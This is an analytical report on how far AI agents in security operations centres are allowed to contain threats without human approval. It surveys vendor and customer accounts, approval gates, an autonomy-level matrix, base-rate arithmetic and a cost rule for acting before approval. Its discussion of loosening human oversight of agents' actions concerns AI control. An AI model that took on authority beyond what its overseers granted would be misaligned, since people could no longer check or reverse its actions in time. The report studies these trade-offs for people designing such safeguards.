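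SentinelOne opened its August announcement by saying that Purple AI and its workflow software "now" execute responses, but further down it said the workflow features were "expected to be generally available later this quarter". Customers could turn on the investigations that day, but not necessarily the feature that lets a model choose the response.

SentinelOne also reported more than 8,500 autonomous investigations a day and said over a third of eligible customers were running the feature. It didn't say how many of those investigations led to automatic containment, or how many customers had allowed it.

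In June, Purple AI also would not have investigated the clerk's case automatically, because only EDR alerts could start an automatic investigation and her laptop raised none. The August features would let the firm start an investigation from any point in a workflow, which could include her "impossible traveler" alert.

### Torq's rule for executives

Torq is a startup that sells an AI platform for SOCs. In the 2026 guide *Agentic AI Security Guardrails*, Cohen, Torq's director of AI, describes the platform's approval rules, which are based on three levels of confidence. At high confidence, the agents can contain a threat and close the case without a person. At medium confidence, they finish the investigation but wait for an analyst before containing anything. At low confidence, they pass the case to a person with whatever evidence they have. The customer's SOC sets the thresholds.

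Whether Torq's agents act without approval depends on whose account is affected as well as on confidence. In one of Cohen's examples, a vice-president's account appears to sign in from two countries within 30 minutes. Socrates, the agent that coordinates the others, checks the sign-in history and whether the executive was using a VPN, which can make a person appear to be in another country. It then prepares to end the sessions, reset the password and require new registration for multi-factor authentication. Because the customer has defined executives' accounts as high-impact, the response waits for an analyst to approve, change or reject it. Torq's agents would act immediately on the same evidence against an ordinary employee.

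The rule makes sense if locking out executives by mistake does the most damage, and Cohen calls disabling an executive's account "a career risk". But attackers also want those accounts most, because an email from the chief executive can persuade somebody to send money, and requiring approval gives attackers more time to use them. A payroll clerk counts as an ordinary employee, so the agents could lock her out without approval, which could delay payroll. A firm could fix this by requiring approval for accounts whose loss would stop important work, and by updating the list when somebody new takes over that work.

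Torq also sets fixed limits on each agent, so an agent that handles email, for example, can't change identity systems. But those limits don't necessarily apply to the agents as a group. In Cohen's phishing example, Socrates calls on agents to remove the email from every inbox, check computers for signs of an attack and start containment if needed. A customer who wants to know whether a reported email could lead to a disabled account has to check what every agent that Socrates can call is allowed to do.

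Cohen says this design already runs in production, but his examples are scenarios and don't show how many customers have allowed containment without approval.

### Providers that keep a person before the action

In a July 2025 FAQ, eSentire (2025), an MDR provider, said its Atlas AI couldn't isolate a computer or take any other direct action without a person's approval. The system uses other companies' generative models to investigate alerts, and at the time it could only collect evidence. eSentire wrote that analysts review the findings to ensure they are accurate and fit the customer's "business context and risk tolerance".

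eSentire also reported that its experts agreed with 95% of Atlas AI's investigations. That is a good result for a first draft. For an agent acting alone, it would mean that experts disagreed with one investigation in 20, though some of those disagreements might not have changed the response. The company says the system does five hours of investigation in under seven minutes, so it gets most of the time saving without giving the model any authority.

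*What is an agentic security operations platform?* describes a similar design from Elastic, whose customers run its software themselves. The software investigates and prepares a response, and "every action is approved before it executes". Elastic argues for this because the analyst should be able to follow the evidence, judge how confident the system is and reject its conclusion. It also warns that decisions nobody can audit may cause problems with regulators.

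Elastic's rule is looser in the FAQ on the same page, where the company says an analyst approves "every significant response". That wording leaves room for insignificant responses to run unapproved. The company also says that containment has to happen faster than a queue of people can manage. Requests awaiting approval are in such a queue, so Elastic's customers can have both human approval and fast containment only if an analyst is ready when the request arrives.

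Critical Start, another MDR provider, requires prior human approval only for "sensitive" actions, according to Help Net Security's *Critical Start expands MDR capabilities with multi-agent AI system* (2026). As with CrowdStrike's approval gate, the announcement doesn't define the word. Critical Start's Response Agent prepares fixed response steps and runs them through the company's automation software, without direct access to other products. One reason the company gives for requiring approval is that a clear point of accountability helps it offer contractual guarantees about its service.

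Justin Bajko, Expel's co-founder, says that models change weekly but "the judgment call in the middle of an incident" still needs human expertise (Expel, 2026). He doesn't say which steps an analyst must approve, and Expel's software can already disable an account through a fixed procedure. *Advancing AI Powered SecOps* likewise says that analysts stay in control of response decisions in BDO's managed service.

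| Product | Actions and targets | Default | What waits for a person | Language model's role | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackpoint Cyber AI SOC Agent | Suspends Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace accounts, ends sessions, forces password resets | Acts alone above Blackpoint's threshold | Cases below the threshold | Likely, but not confirmed | Generally available, July 2026 |
| Pondurance Kanati in MDR Essentials | Ends sessions, revokes tokens, resets passwords, suspends accounts | Acts alone at high confidence | Ambiguous cases | Implied by its use of Amazon Bedrock | Announced March 2026 for release by 30 April |
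| SentinelOne Purple AI | Response steps in the customer's workflows | An administrator has to activate it | Whatever the customer chooses | Confirmed | Investigations available June 2026; new workflow features announced in August |
| Torq | Contains phishing, ends sessions, resets passwords, fixes cloud settings | Depends on the customer's thresholds | Medium or low confidence, and accounts the customer marks as high-impact | Agents reason about each case | In production in 2026, according to Torq |
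| Critical Start SOC AI | Fixed response steps, not listed individually | Not stated | "Sensitive" actions | Agents reason about each alert; model not named | Released June 2026 |
| eSentire Atlas AI | Collects evidence only | No containment | Every response | Confirmed | In use July 2025 |
| Elastic | Prepares and executes responses | Approval first | "Every action", or every "significant" one | Confirmed | A stated design, undated |

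### Why a managed provider might grant authority sooner

Blackpoint and Pondurance sell automatic containment as a normal part of a service, while SentinelOne and Torq let each customer decide whether to use it. Managed providers can adopt automatic containment first more easily for several reasons. No provider explains them all, so the reasons below are partly inferred from how these services work.

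A provider can test an agent on far more cases. Blackpoint says it disrupted a compromised cloud account every 18 minutes on average in 2025, which is about 80 a day. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of an agent's containments are wrong, a tester needs about 300 in a row without a mistake. At Blackpoint's rate, 300 cases arrive in under four days.

A single firm would need much longer to run the same test. If Blackpoint's figure covers roughly the million accounts the company mentions elsewhere, about one account in 34 is compromised each year. A firm with 300 employees would then see around nine cases a year and need more than 30 years. This estimate is rough, but even if it is off by a factor of ten, the firm can't tell from its own incidents whether the agent is reliable enough, so it has to trust the vendor's evidence or accept more risk.

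Handling more cases doesn't teach a provider how each customer works, though. Blackpoint may have seen thousands of stolen sessions and still not know that a particular clerk runs payroll on Thursdays or that her manager is travelling in Portugal. eSentire asks people to check findings against the customer's business, which requires this kind of knowledge. An agent can be very accurate about attacks in general and still make the same mistake about one unusual client every month.

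The provider can also reverse mistakes at any hour because its analysts are on duty all night. At the manufacturing firm, a wrongful containment at 18:36 would stay in place until the only analyst was free.

But the provider's analysts could also approve containment first, which might take only a minute or two with a full night shift. So a managed provider can allow automatic containment more safely than most customers can, but it also loses less by requiring approval. That may be why eSentire and Blackpoint, which both have analysts on duty around the clock, reached opposite conclusions. Cost probably matters too, since Blackpoint tells its partners that the agent helps its SOC grow without partners having to add staff for each new client.

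Finally, the customer has usually agreed in advance to what the provider may do. Ontinue (2026), an MDR provider, quotes the research firm IDC as recommending Ontinue to buyers who value "clear rules of engagement" and "preapproved response actions". IDC adds that people still validate high-risk decisions. If a provider's analysts already have permission to disable accounts, letting an agent do so requires no new access. Blackpoint says the process after an agent's false positive is the same as for any other action by its SOC.

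This makes the change easy for the provider to make and for the customer to miss. A firm that agreed to let Blackpoint's analysts suspend accounts may have assumed that a person would read the evidence first. Under the same permission, an agent can now suspend an employee's account before any analyst has looked at the case. A customer of software such as SentinelOne's has to change a setting to allow this, so at least one person at the firm knows about it. An MDR customer should check whether its agreement covers only the actions or also says who may decide to take them.

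Giving one agent authority over many clients also means that a single mistake can affect many of them. If a popular VPN company started using new addresses and Blackpoint's agent mistook them for an attacker's, the agent could suspend employees' accounts at dozens of firms within minutes, and all of those firms would call the same analysts. A provider can limit the damage by stopping the agent when it contains far more accounts than usual in an hour. Blackpoint mentions guardrails that its analysts define, but doesn't say whether they include such a limit.

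## What have the organisations using these agents reported?

The customers quoted by CrowdStrike and Blackpoint are pleased with the products, but none describes an agent containing a particular threat without approval. Companies that run agents in their own SOCs give more detail. Some let agents close harmless alerts on their own, but people still decide how to respond to real attacks.

### What vendors' customers say

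CrowdStrike quotes three customers on the Charlotte AI product page. Emmett Koen, a senior director of cybersecurity operations at the food company Mondelez, says Charlotte AI helps analysts quickly understand what is happening and gives the team "confidence and consistency". Sean Hays of American Express says AgentWorks lets his team build a reliable agent with a fraction of the effort that other platforms require. He refers to "select use cases" without naming them. Steve Tieland of the software company Pegasystems values governance and describes AgentWorks as "testable, traceable, capped, and versioned".

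All three reports could equally describe an agent that only writes summaries. Tieland is the most relevant to containment, because a company would want those controls before it let an agent isolate computers, but it would want most of them for a report-writing agent too.

CrowdStrike also publishes figures that it attributes to customers' own assessments, including responses that are three times faster and a 90% reduction in response time. Three times faster is a reduction of about 67%, so the two figures must come from different customers or measure different things.

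Sean Furman, president of Blackpoint customer STF Consulting, says in Help Net Security's *Blackpoint AI SOC Agent autonomously contains identity-based attacks* that Blackpoint's SOC has been an extension of his team for five years, and that its AI and analysts together give him confidence. He doesn't mention any account being suspended. He was speaking at the agent's launch, so he can have had little experience with the finished product.

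Other vendors' customers mostly report saving time. The examples below come from Google's *Reinventing the SOC with agentic AI*, Microsoft's summary of customer results and its case study of Auckland Transport, and *One of the world's largest, most successful agentic security deployments* by 7AI, a startup that sells security agents.

| Organisation and speaker | Product | Reported result | What remains unclear |
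|---|---|---|---|
| Apex Fintech Solutions (Hector Peña) | Google Security Operations | Investigations now take 15 to 30 minutes | Why they take so much longer than the 60 seconds Google advertises for its agent |
| Lloyds Banking Group (Matt Rowe) | Google Security Operations | Fewer low-value alerts | Whether an agent contributed, since Rowe praises the platform's engineering and openness |
| Auckland Transport (Christophe Demoor) | Microsoft's security products | Agents help staff avoid missing threats | Which responses the agents carry out |
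| TÜV SÜD | Security Copilot | Threat analysis 60–70% faster | What happens after the analysis |
| Elanco | Security Copilot and Defender Experts | Response times up to 50% shorter | How much is due to the human analysts in Defender Experts |
| DXC Technology (Mike Baker) | 7AI | 80% less time spent by first-line analysts, and 95–99% fewer tickets for people | How many tickets the agents closed wrongly |

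Even DXC's range of 95% to 99% is imprecise, because a 95% reduction leaves people with five times as many tickets as a 99% reduction. DXC and 7AI now sell a service that they say covers everything from alerts to remediation, but Baker's figures measure analysts' work, not containment.

Some of these results may also have little to do with agents. Google says in its guide that SOCs using its triage agent report 65% faster responses, and cites a Forrester study. Elsewhere in the guide, it cites a Forrester study of the whole platform from July 2025, four months before the agent's public preview. If the 65% figure comes from that study, few of the customers studied can have used the agent. A customer quoted in Palo Alto Networks' *The SOC Is Now Agentic* halved its median response time, but credits this to moving its tools onto one platform.

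Among named customers, QNET's parent company still provides the clearest confirmation of an automatic containment, but that containment was carried out by Defender's attack disruption, not a language-model agent.

### Closing alerts at St. Luke's

St. Luke's University Health Network, a hospital group with more than 23,000 employees, has let a phishing triage agent make some decisions alone. In Microsoft's *St. Luke’s saves nearly 200 hours monthly with AI-powered Security Copilot agents* (2025), Krista Arndt, the network's associate chief information security officer, says the agent saves nearly 200 hours a month by closing thousands of false positives. This is plausible, since 200 hours would cover 3,000 reported emails at four minutes each.

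Wayde Williams, a security engineer at one organisation using such an agent, found its explanations detailed and accurate. Over time, the team decided it no longer needed to check every incident, which gave the agent more authority in practice even though its permissions hadn't changed.

The case study doesn't include the number of alerts the agent closed wrongly, and the team will find fewer of these mistakes now that it checks fewer incidents. The owner of a wrongly disabled account usually phones to report it, but someone whose phishing report is wrongly closed may assume the email was harmless, and nobody complains until the attacker does something visible. St. Luke's could estimate the agent's error rate by having analysts recheck a random sample of closed alerts each week, but the case study doesn't mention one.

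### Elastic's account of its own SOC

The most detailed account comes from Elastic's internal security team. Elastic sells the software the team uses, so it benefits from good results, but it has also published an embarrassing failure.

Elastic describes a pipeline that handles tens of thousands of alerts a month. It begins with ordinary database queries. For an alert that involves an internet address, the pipeline runs up to 16 queries to check whether the address belongs to the company. One of them looks for a recent low-risk sign-in from that address. If any query finds a match, the pipeline closes the alert without using a language model. Elastic considers this cheaper and more predictable than using one.

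For the remaining alerts, the pipeline searches more than 20 data sources for context, such as the user's job, recent sign-in locations and other alerts. An Initial Triage agent reads the results and returns a verdict with high or low confidence. If the verdict is a false positive with high confidence, the pipeline closes the alert. Otherwise, it opens a case and calls agents that specialise in particular systems, such as Windows or Okta, a sign-in service.

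These specialists are instructed to report only facts, without calling anything malicious or harmless, so that one agent's interpretation doesn't influence the final verdict. A Final Review agent then reads the case and gives the verdict. It can consult Elastic's published threat research but can't search for more evidence about the alert. If it is also highly confident that the alert is a false positive, the pipeline closes the case.

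The pipeline can therefore close an alert at three points without human involvement. When the Final Review agent is highly confident that an attack is real, it lists recommended actions. The pipeline can then raise the case's severity and message an analyst, but the attacker keeps access until the analyst responds.

Elastic's product walk-through describes a more ambitious setup, in which the software isolates a computer before the analyst gets the message. The walk-through seems to illustrate what a customer could build. It also conflicts with Elastic's statement elsewhere that a person approves every action.

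### From 60% to 92%

When Elastic's team first connected its alerts to agents, the verdicts were right only about 60% of the time. According to Elastic, analysts stopped reading the agents' summaries because reading a wrong one took longer than triaging the case by hand.

If Elastic had asked those analysts to approve containments, the approval gate would have protected users only if the analysts had repeated the investigation themselves rather than approving the actions without reading the evidence.

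Elastic raised the figure to 92% without changing the model. It gave the agents three more kinds of information: the instructions its engineers write for each detection rule, personnel data such as whether the user had just joined or was about to leave, and the reasons analysts gave for closing cases under the same rule in the past 30 days. The old cases show where earlier verdicts were wrong and why.

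The 92% is the share of verdicts that match the reason an analyst gives for closing the case. The analyst can see the agent's verdict first, and a button labelled "Close Case: AI Correct" fills in the notes and closes the case with one click. This makes agreeing so easy that analysts may accept some verdicts they would once have questioned, and those would count as correct. Elastic could test this by hiding the verdict from analysts in a sample of cases.

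Like CrowdStrike's agreement figure, the 92% also combines missed attacks and false alarms.

Elastic's two posts differ on who closes alerts. In one, the pipeline automatically closes high-confidence false positives, while in the other, analysts close most alerts with a click. The team may use both methods for different alerts, but readers can't tell what share of alerts the pipeline closes without a person.

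### Salesforce and Microsoft

Salesforce's security team built an agent to triage several hundred alerts a day. In *How Salesforce Built an AI Security Agent for Autonomous Threat Triage*, Mor Levi, the vice president in charge, says the team first ran it on old cases, where it agreed with analysts about 95% of the time. She says low-confidence cases stay with people while high-confidence ones "move faster", but doesn't say whether the agent closes the high-confidence cases. Several agents review each decision, and the team makes spot checks.

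Levi says the next challenge is to automate parts of the response, with the aim of reducing containment time by 20%, and that this will need strong safeguards against disrupting users or systems. So by her account, the agent does not yet have containment authority, although it agrees with analysts about as often as eSentire's does.

Two other Salesforce employees presented a system that was further along in *Beyond the Chatbot*, a conference talk in March 2026 (Smith and Sharma, 2026). According to an online summary that appears to be machine-written, nine agents went from an alert to containment, and then to a new detection rule, in under ten minutes. But this was a demonstration, and according to the same summary, the talk gave little engineering detail. Another write-up, based on the talk's abstract, describes a supervising agent that gives narrow tasks, including containment, to other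 agents with limited tools. Neither write-up says whether a person approved the containment, or whether Salesforce uses the system this way on real attacks.

Microsoft has reported on Defender Experts, its own managed service. *Charting the Future of SOC* (Liu, Bharadwaja and Kumar, 2025) states that agents work on 75% of the phishing and malware incidents in the service's analyst queue. The agents reach a verdict, summarise the evidence, draft questions for the customer and suggest remediation steps. Microsoft says people and agents together resolve incidents nearly 72% faster.

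Microsoft first tested these agents on old incidents, then had them investigate new ones alongside analysts in what it calls "dark mode", and then ran a pilot with selected customers. People continued to review the results when it expanded the agents' use. Liu and colleagues don't say how often the reviewers changed a verdict.

In a white paper, Microsoft says its internal security team uses agents to investigate 75% of incoming incidents, and calls this a move "from manual analysis to automated containment". Liu and colleagues also report a figure of 75%, but they count only phishing and malware incidents that reach the analysts, and their agents suggest remediation without carrying it out. If the white paper is citing the same figure, it overstates both the range of incidents covered and what the agents do.

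Anthropic's *eSentire scales elite cybersecurity expertise with Claude in Amazon Bedrock* reports 95% agreement with eSentire's analysts across 1,000 investigations. Huntress, another security provider, has an agent called Athena that investigates and writes reports. Aimee Simpson, a marketing director at Huntress, told SiliconANGLE (2026) that when the agent isn't confident, the case goes straight to a human analyst.

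### Why they grant some authority and withhold the rest

Organisations that delegate triage usually say they do it because of the number of alerts. Levi says her analysts can't keep up by hand, and Elastic says hiring doesn't scale. This is a good reason to let an agent close alerts, but a weaker one for letting it contain threats. Of the 4,484 daily alerts in the earlier example, about 4,439 were harmless and 45 were real. At five minutes each, analysts would need 370 hours to review the harmless ones, but less than four to approve a response to each of the real ones. Speed is the better reason for containing threats without approval, especially at night, and Furman cites it when he says that "every minute matters".

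Organisations that withhold authority mostly worry about wrong decisions. The security chief of an unnamed Fortune 500 company told Asplund, in *CISO at F500 Company on automating security operations with AI agents*, that people make the final decision on every action and every closure. The company built its own triage agents on OpenAI's models and wants more historical data before it trusts them. The security chief would first let the agents close duplicates and false positives, and eventually wants them to fix problems too.

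He worries less about downtime, because the agents work within the security team under tight restrictions. That makes sense for agents that only sort alerts. But an agent that can isolate servers could cause downtime by making a wrong decision, so he would have to revisit that view before giving an agent containment authority.

Mitiga, a security vendor, argues in a blog post that a bad recommendation wastes a few minutes, but revoking someone's credentials while they are closing a sale can make the company lose trust in the security team. It says a company should give an agent authority over one class of decision at a time, when evidence the company has collected itself supports doing so.

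Bendigo Bank, in Australia, is also cautious. In iTnews' *Bendigo Bank aims to have Australia's "first agentic SOC"*, its spokesman, Ananthapavan, says the bank is at a "very early stage" with agents on Google's platform. It will keep people involved while it builds confidence, and then look for "the right time to pull humans out of the loop". He doesn't say what evidence would show that the time had come. Cyber Daily reported that he was speaking at a Google event.

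Commonwealth Bank has built two agents, according to iTnews' *CBA builds two AI agents to boost cyber defences*, which reported on a talk by Andrew Pade, who runs the bank's cyber defence operations. One agent, which looks for threats, had been in production for about a year. The bank's tools cut the time to assess a new threat from two days to 30 minutes, according to *Commonwealth Bank in Australia Deploys Custom AI Threat Hunter* (Apostol, 2026). The other agent supports responses only by collecting information and helping to advise people on their decisions, according to Cyber Daily's *CBA’s new AI agent duo aim to bolster cyber security* (2026). The bank therefore saves most of its time before anyone has to decide whether to contain a threat.

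### The figures that would make an account useful

A company deciding whether to let an agent contain threats needs to know how often other companies' agents have done so, and what happened when those agents were wrong. The accounts above give no clear figure for any of the five measures below.

| Figure | What it would show | Closest published evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Containments executed, by type and period | Whether the agent uses its authority, and on what | Blackpoint's rate of about 80 cloud accounts a day, which is for 2025, before it released its agent |
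| Share reversed because they were wrong | How often the agent harms innocent users | Disagreement with analysts of 8% at Elastic and about 5% at Salesforce and eSentire, but over verdicts, not containments |
| Time to reverse a wrong containment | How long a mistake lasts | Blackpoint's promise to re-enable an account "immediately" once the customer gets in touch |
| Attacks missed, including wrongly closed alerts | What the agent overlooks | The same disagreement rates, which also include false alarms |
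| Time an action waits for approval | How much an approval gate delays the response | Investigation times from Elastic and Google, which stop before approval |

The total number of reversals is a poor measure of an agent's mistakes, because a team also reconnects a correctly isolated computer once it has removed the attacker. To count the mistakes, the team has to record why it reversed each action. Even then, it will miss some, such as a wrongly isolated spare laptop that nobody tries to use.

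The figures are most useful together. An agent that rarely contains anything will have few containments reversed but may miss many attacks. If analysts approve every request within seconds, the approval step adds little delay, but the analysts may not be reading the evidence.

Vendors could publish more of this data than their customers can, because they see many more cases. TechInformed noted that Google's account of its triage agent lacks false-positive rates and the range of results across customers. Blackpoint may be best placed to publish reversal figures, because customers must contact its analysts to restore a wrongly suspended account.

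## How can a team decide which actions an agent may take alone?

Other organisations have published little about how often their agents contain the wrong target, so a team has to decide for itself which actions to delegate. Published guidance repeatedly uses four criteria: whether someone can reverse the action, how many people or systems it affects, how critical the target is, and how confident the agent is in its verdict. Sources differ on how to apply these criteria, even to an action as ordinary as isolating a laptop. In many cases, a team can decide by comparing the harm an attacker does while an action waits for approval with the harm a wrong action would do.

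### Four criteria, applied differently

The criteria for this decision predate language-model agents. *High-Benefit/Low-Regret Automated Actions as Common Practice* (Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, 2018) sorts automated responses by their benefit and their "regret", meaning the disruption they cause to the organisation's own work. It recommends automating low-regret actions, such as blocking a suspicious address that nobody at the company has ever contacted, even when the threat is unconfirmed. When benefit and regret are both high, it leaves each organisation to set the amount of oversight according to its appetite for risk.

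*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, suggests automating some containment, such as moving a compromised computer to an isolated network, while also letting responders choose actions by hand. Its risk factors include how critical the asset is and how easily the organisation can recover. It also suggests considering how long a measure will last. Isolating a computer for 20 minutes until an analyst arrives disrupts work much less than isolating it all weekend.

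The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), Australia's cyber security agency, gives varying advice on which actions need human approval. Its *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026) recommends approval for "high impact or state-changing actions". Taken literally, this covers all containment, because even isolating one laptop changes its state. But the same guide describes AI running several response playbooks at once, with human oversight only for high-impact decisions, so a team could cite it to support requiring approval for all containment or only for high-impact actions. ASD's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is narrower. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it recommends approval "where the cost of error is high", and its examples include system resets and the deletion of critical records.

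Two companies that sell managed security services, Vijilan and UnderDefense, disagree about which actions an agent may take alone. Vijilan's *Governing Autonomous Response* recommends automating computer isolation and session suspension first, because they are narrow and reversible. UnderDefense's *Human in the Loop SOC Design* (2026) lists isolating a computer and suspending an account among the "irreversible" actions that should always wait for a person.

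People seem to mean different things by "reversible". An analyst can reconnect an isolated laptop with a few clicks, but that doesn't undo the sales call its owner missed. Lenny Zeltser, a security practitioner who published a framework for these decisions in 2026, gives a more useful definition, in which an action is reversible if someone can undo it faster than the damage spreads.

The table applies the criteria to four actions. Isolating a firm's only domain controller, the server that checks sign-ins across a Windows network, can stop nearly everyone from working.

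| Action | Can someone reverse it? | Who is affected | How critical the target is | Reasonable starting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate a laptop | Yes, from the EDR console | Usually one person | Usually low, but higher if the laptop runs payroll or factory equipment | The agent acts alone at high confidence, up to a fixed number of laptops |
| Revoke a session | No, but the user can sign in again | One person, for a few minutes | Low | The agent acts alone, even at moderate confidence |
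| Disable an executive's account | Yes, but email may take more than half an hour to return | The executive and anyone waiting for a decision | High for the firm and for the attacker | The agent revokes sessions at once, and a person decides whether to disable the account |
| Isolate a domain controller | Yes, but work that failed in the meantime may need repair | Possibly the whole firm | Very high | A senior responder approves it |

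A team should give less weight to an agent's high confidence when the target is critical, because the agent may have seen few similar cases. For example, an executive who travels constantly produces more unusual sign-ins than a clerk who works in one office.

### The Security Autonomy Matrix

Zeltser's Security Autonomy Matrix is a table for recording which actions an AI agent may take alone. Each row covers a workflow in which the agent's mistakes could be damaging or hard to reverse. One column names the workflow, and the other five each record a decision about it.

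The autonomy column uses five levels. At L0, a person does all the work, and at L1 the AI only advises. At L2, the AI performs an action after a person approves it, as with a staged action. At L3, the AI acts alone within set limits and a person handles the exceptions. At L4, the AI acts alone and a person audits it afterwards. Zeltser considers the move from L2 to L3 the biggest jump in authority, because a person no longer approves each action.

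A team sets a separate level for each of five classes of agent action: Read, Write, Send, Spend and Delete. An agent might read logs at L4 but need approval for every message it sends outside the team. A Write differs from a Delete in that the agent could undo every change itself, in the same system and without a saved copy. Isolating a computer is a Write because the agent can reconnect it, while killing a process is a Delete because it destroys the contents of the process's memory, which may have been the only evidence of the attack.

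By this test, revoking a session looks like a Delete, since the agent can't restore the session and the user has to create a new one. Isolating a domain controller is a Write. A team that allowed all Writes and required approval for all Deletes would therefore let the agent isolate a domain controller without approval, even though that is dangerous and revoking a session is nearly harmless. A team using the matrix can avoid this by setting levels separately for each workflow and considering what Zeltser calls the blast radius, the damage a wrong action could cause.

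The manufacturing firm could fill in a row for the accounts clerk's case as follows.

| Column | What it records | The firm's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow | The task and the event that starts it | Stolen Microsoft 365 session, started by an "impossible traveler" alert |
| Autonomy by action class | A level for each class, with limits | Read L4 (sign-in logs and mailbox activity); Delete L3 (revokes sessions at high confidence, for up to five employees an hour); Write L2 (disables accounts); Send L1 (drafts a message to the employee) |
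| Accountable person | Who answers for the agent's actions and renews its authority | The head of IT security |
| Gate | Who approves, overrides or reverses which actions | The analyst on shift approves each disabled account, except that the head of IT security decides for executives |
| Residual risk and safeguard | The harm that remains possible and what limits it | The agent could sign someone out during urgent work, so every revocation alerts the analyst, and the employee can sign in again |
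| Reevaluation trigger and expiration | Events that reopen the decision, and an end date | Two wrong revocations in a quarter return Delete to L2; a new model reopens the row; the row expires after six months |

Under this row, the agent revokes the clerk's sessions at 18:36 and leaves the request to disable her account for the analyst to review at 19:00. The attacker knows her password but would need another second factor to get back in. If the agent is wrong, the clerk signs in again and finishes the payroll run.

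The firm would have to keep the two steps separate in its software, because under Zeltser's rules an action that spans several classes takes the lowest of their levels. A single script that revoked sessions and disabled the account would therefore have to wait for approval. The firm would also have to check that its products can enforce the row, since Zeltser warns that few can hold one class of action for approval while letting another run. If neither the software nor a manual check can enforce a level, he advises lowering the level. He also recommends giving an agent a separate identity for each workflow, because otherwise the agent would have the permissions of its most permissive row in every workflow.

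When a row expires, any class above L2 drops to L2 until the accountable person renews the row. Zeltser intends this to be inconvenient so that people renew promptly. The drop also applies to reading, so if the firm's row expired on a Friday night, the agent couldn't examine the sign-in logs without someone approving each query. The firm should choose an expiry date that falls on a working day.

Zeltser lets agents earn more autonomy through good performance. In his hypothetical example for isolating computers, three months of accurate isolations justify moving an agent from L2 to L3, limited to high-confidence detections and five workstations per incident. A minimum number of cases would be a better test than a period of time, because a small firm may have too few cases in three months. If an agent isolated only ten computers in that time, it would have about a one in 18 chance of getting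 them all right even if its error rate were 25%.

Zeltser's guide doesn't include results from any organisation that has used the matrix. For now, the matrix is useful mainly because it requires a team to write down what its agents may do and to make someone accountable for it.

### How many teams have a policy?

Zeltser cites a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, as evidence that teams need such a record. The survey report, *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026), confirms his figures. It reports that 41% of organisations use generative AI for security tasks under strict policy, 39% use it informally with no policy, and 13% want to use it but don't yet.

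These figures cover uses such as analysing logs and writing code, so they don't mean that 39% of organisations let agents isolate computers and have no policy. All 536 respondents worked at organisations that were adopting AI or planning to, so the sample doesn't represent companies in general. The sponsors included Google, Microsoft and other vendors (SANS Institute, 2026).

In the same survey, 37% of respondents said they had confidence in AI decisions about incident response without human involvement, but only 30% said so about confirming that a threat is real. This is odd, because an agent that can't tell whether a threat is real can't reliably choose a response to it.

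Few teams collect the data to check whether their confidence is justified. Only 17% formally track the AI's false-positive rate, and 25% track its recall, the share of real threats it catches. A team needs both numbers to estimate how many of an agent's containments will be wrong.

### Why 98% accuracy can mean half the containments are wrong

Suppose a SOC receives 1,000 alerts, of which 20 are real attacks and 980 are harmless. An agent classifies 98% of each kind correctly and contains whatever it considers malicious.

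| | Alerts | Agent contains | Agent leaves alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real attacks | 20 | 19.6 | 0.4 |
| Harmless events | 980 | 19.6 | 960.4 |
| Total | 1,000 | 39.2 | 960.8 |

On average, the agent contains 19.6 attackers and 19.6 innocent users or machines, so half its containments are wrong. This happens despite the agent's low error rate because there are 49 harmless alerts for every real one.

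Even if the agent caught all 20 attacks, about half of its containments would still be wrong. If it flagged 0.2% of harmless events instead of 2%, about 9% would be wrong. The team could also let the agent contain threats only for a type of alert that is more often real. If 200 of 1,000 such alerts were real, the original agent would contain 196 attackers and 16 innocent targets, so about 8% of its containments would be wrong.

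A team can't replace the 98% in this example with a vendor's agreement score, such as the one CrowdStrike publishes. The example uses separate rates for real attacks and harmless events, while an agreement score combines them. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 alerts are real and an agent agrees with perfect analysts on 980, which gives it a score of 98%. If all 20 disagreements are missed attacks, the agent contains 30 attackers and no innocent targets. If all 20 are false alarms, it contains 50 attackers and 20 innocent targets, so 29% of its containments are wrong.

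The vendor may also have measured agreement on a mix of alerts that differs from the customer's. A team can get usable figures by running the agent on the team's past alerts and counting errors on real and harmless alerts separately. It will need many harmless alerts, because an error rate of 0.2% produces only two errors in 1,000.

UnderDefense makes a similar argument against full autonomy, but its arithmetic is misleading. The company says that 99% accuracy still means thousands of wrong actions a day across millions of agent decisions. But most of those decisions change nothing. By UnderDefense's own account, investigating a single alert can take more than 100 calls to a language model. There would therefore be far fewer wrong containments than wrong decisions, although wrong containments could make up much more than 1% of all containments, as the example shows.

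### Comparing the cost of waiting with the cost of a mistake

It may be right to let an agent act alone even if half of its containments are wrong. This depends on whether letting it act alone does less harm than not doing so, which a team can judge with a simple rule.

Let p be the chance that an alert the agent wants to act on is real. Let D be the harm an attacker does while the action waits for approval, and C the cost of a wrong action until someone reverses it. If the agent acts at once, the firm pays C whenever the alert is harmless, for an average cost of (1 − p) × C. If the agent waits, the firm suffers D whenever the alert is real, for an average cost of p × D. The agent should act without approval when waiting costs more:

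p × D > (1 − p) × C

This is the same as requiring p > C ÷ (C + D). The more harm a mistake does compared with a delay, the more certain the agent has to be.

In the 1,000-alert example, p is 50%. The table uses that figure for a laptop and for a manufacturing firm's only domain controller, assuming a 24-minute wait for approval. All the costs are invented.

| | Laptop | Domain controller |
|---|---|---|
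| Cost of a wrong action (C) | $200, for two hours of one employee's work | $100,000, for two hours of stopped production |
| Harm while waiting (D) | $5,000, from a 5% chance of a $100,000 loss | $80,000, from a 20% chance of a $400,000 loss |
| Average cost of acting at once | $100 | $50,000 |
| Average cost of waiting | $2,500 | $40,000 |
| Better choice when p is 50% | Act | Wait |
| Act if p is greater than | About 4% | About 56% |

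The agent should isolate the laptop even if the firm has underestimated the cost of a wrong isolation by a factor of ten. The decision is much closer for the domain controller. But if p rises to 90%, acting costs $10,000 on average and waiting costs $72,000, so the rule favours isolating even the firm's most important server.

This conflicts with the usual advice that an agent should always wait for a person's approval before acting on a critical system. That advice is based on the harm a mistake could do, but an attacker who controls a critical system can also do much more damage during a delay. The same is true of executives' accounts. A firm may still prefer to require approval for actions on its domain controller because it can't be sure of its estimates and one mistake could stop the business.

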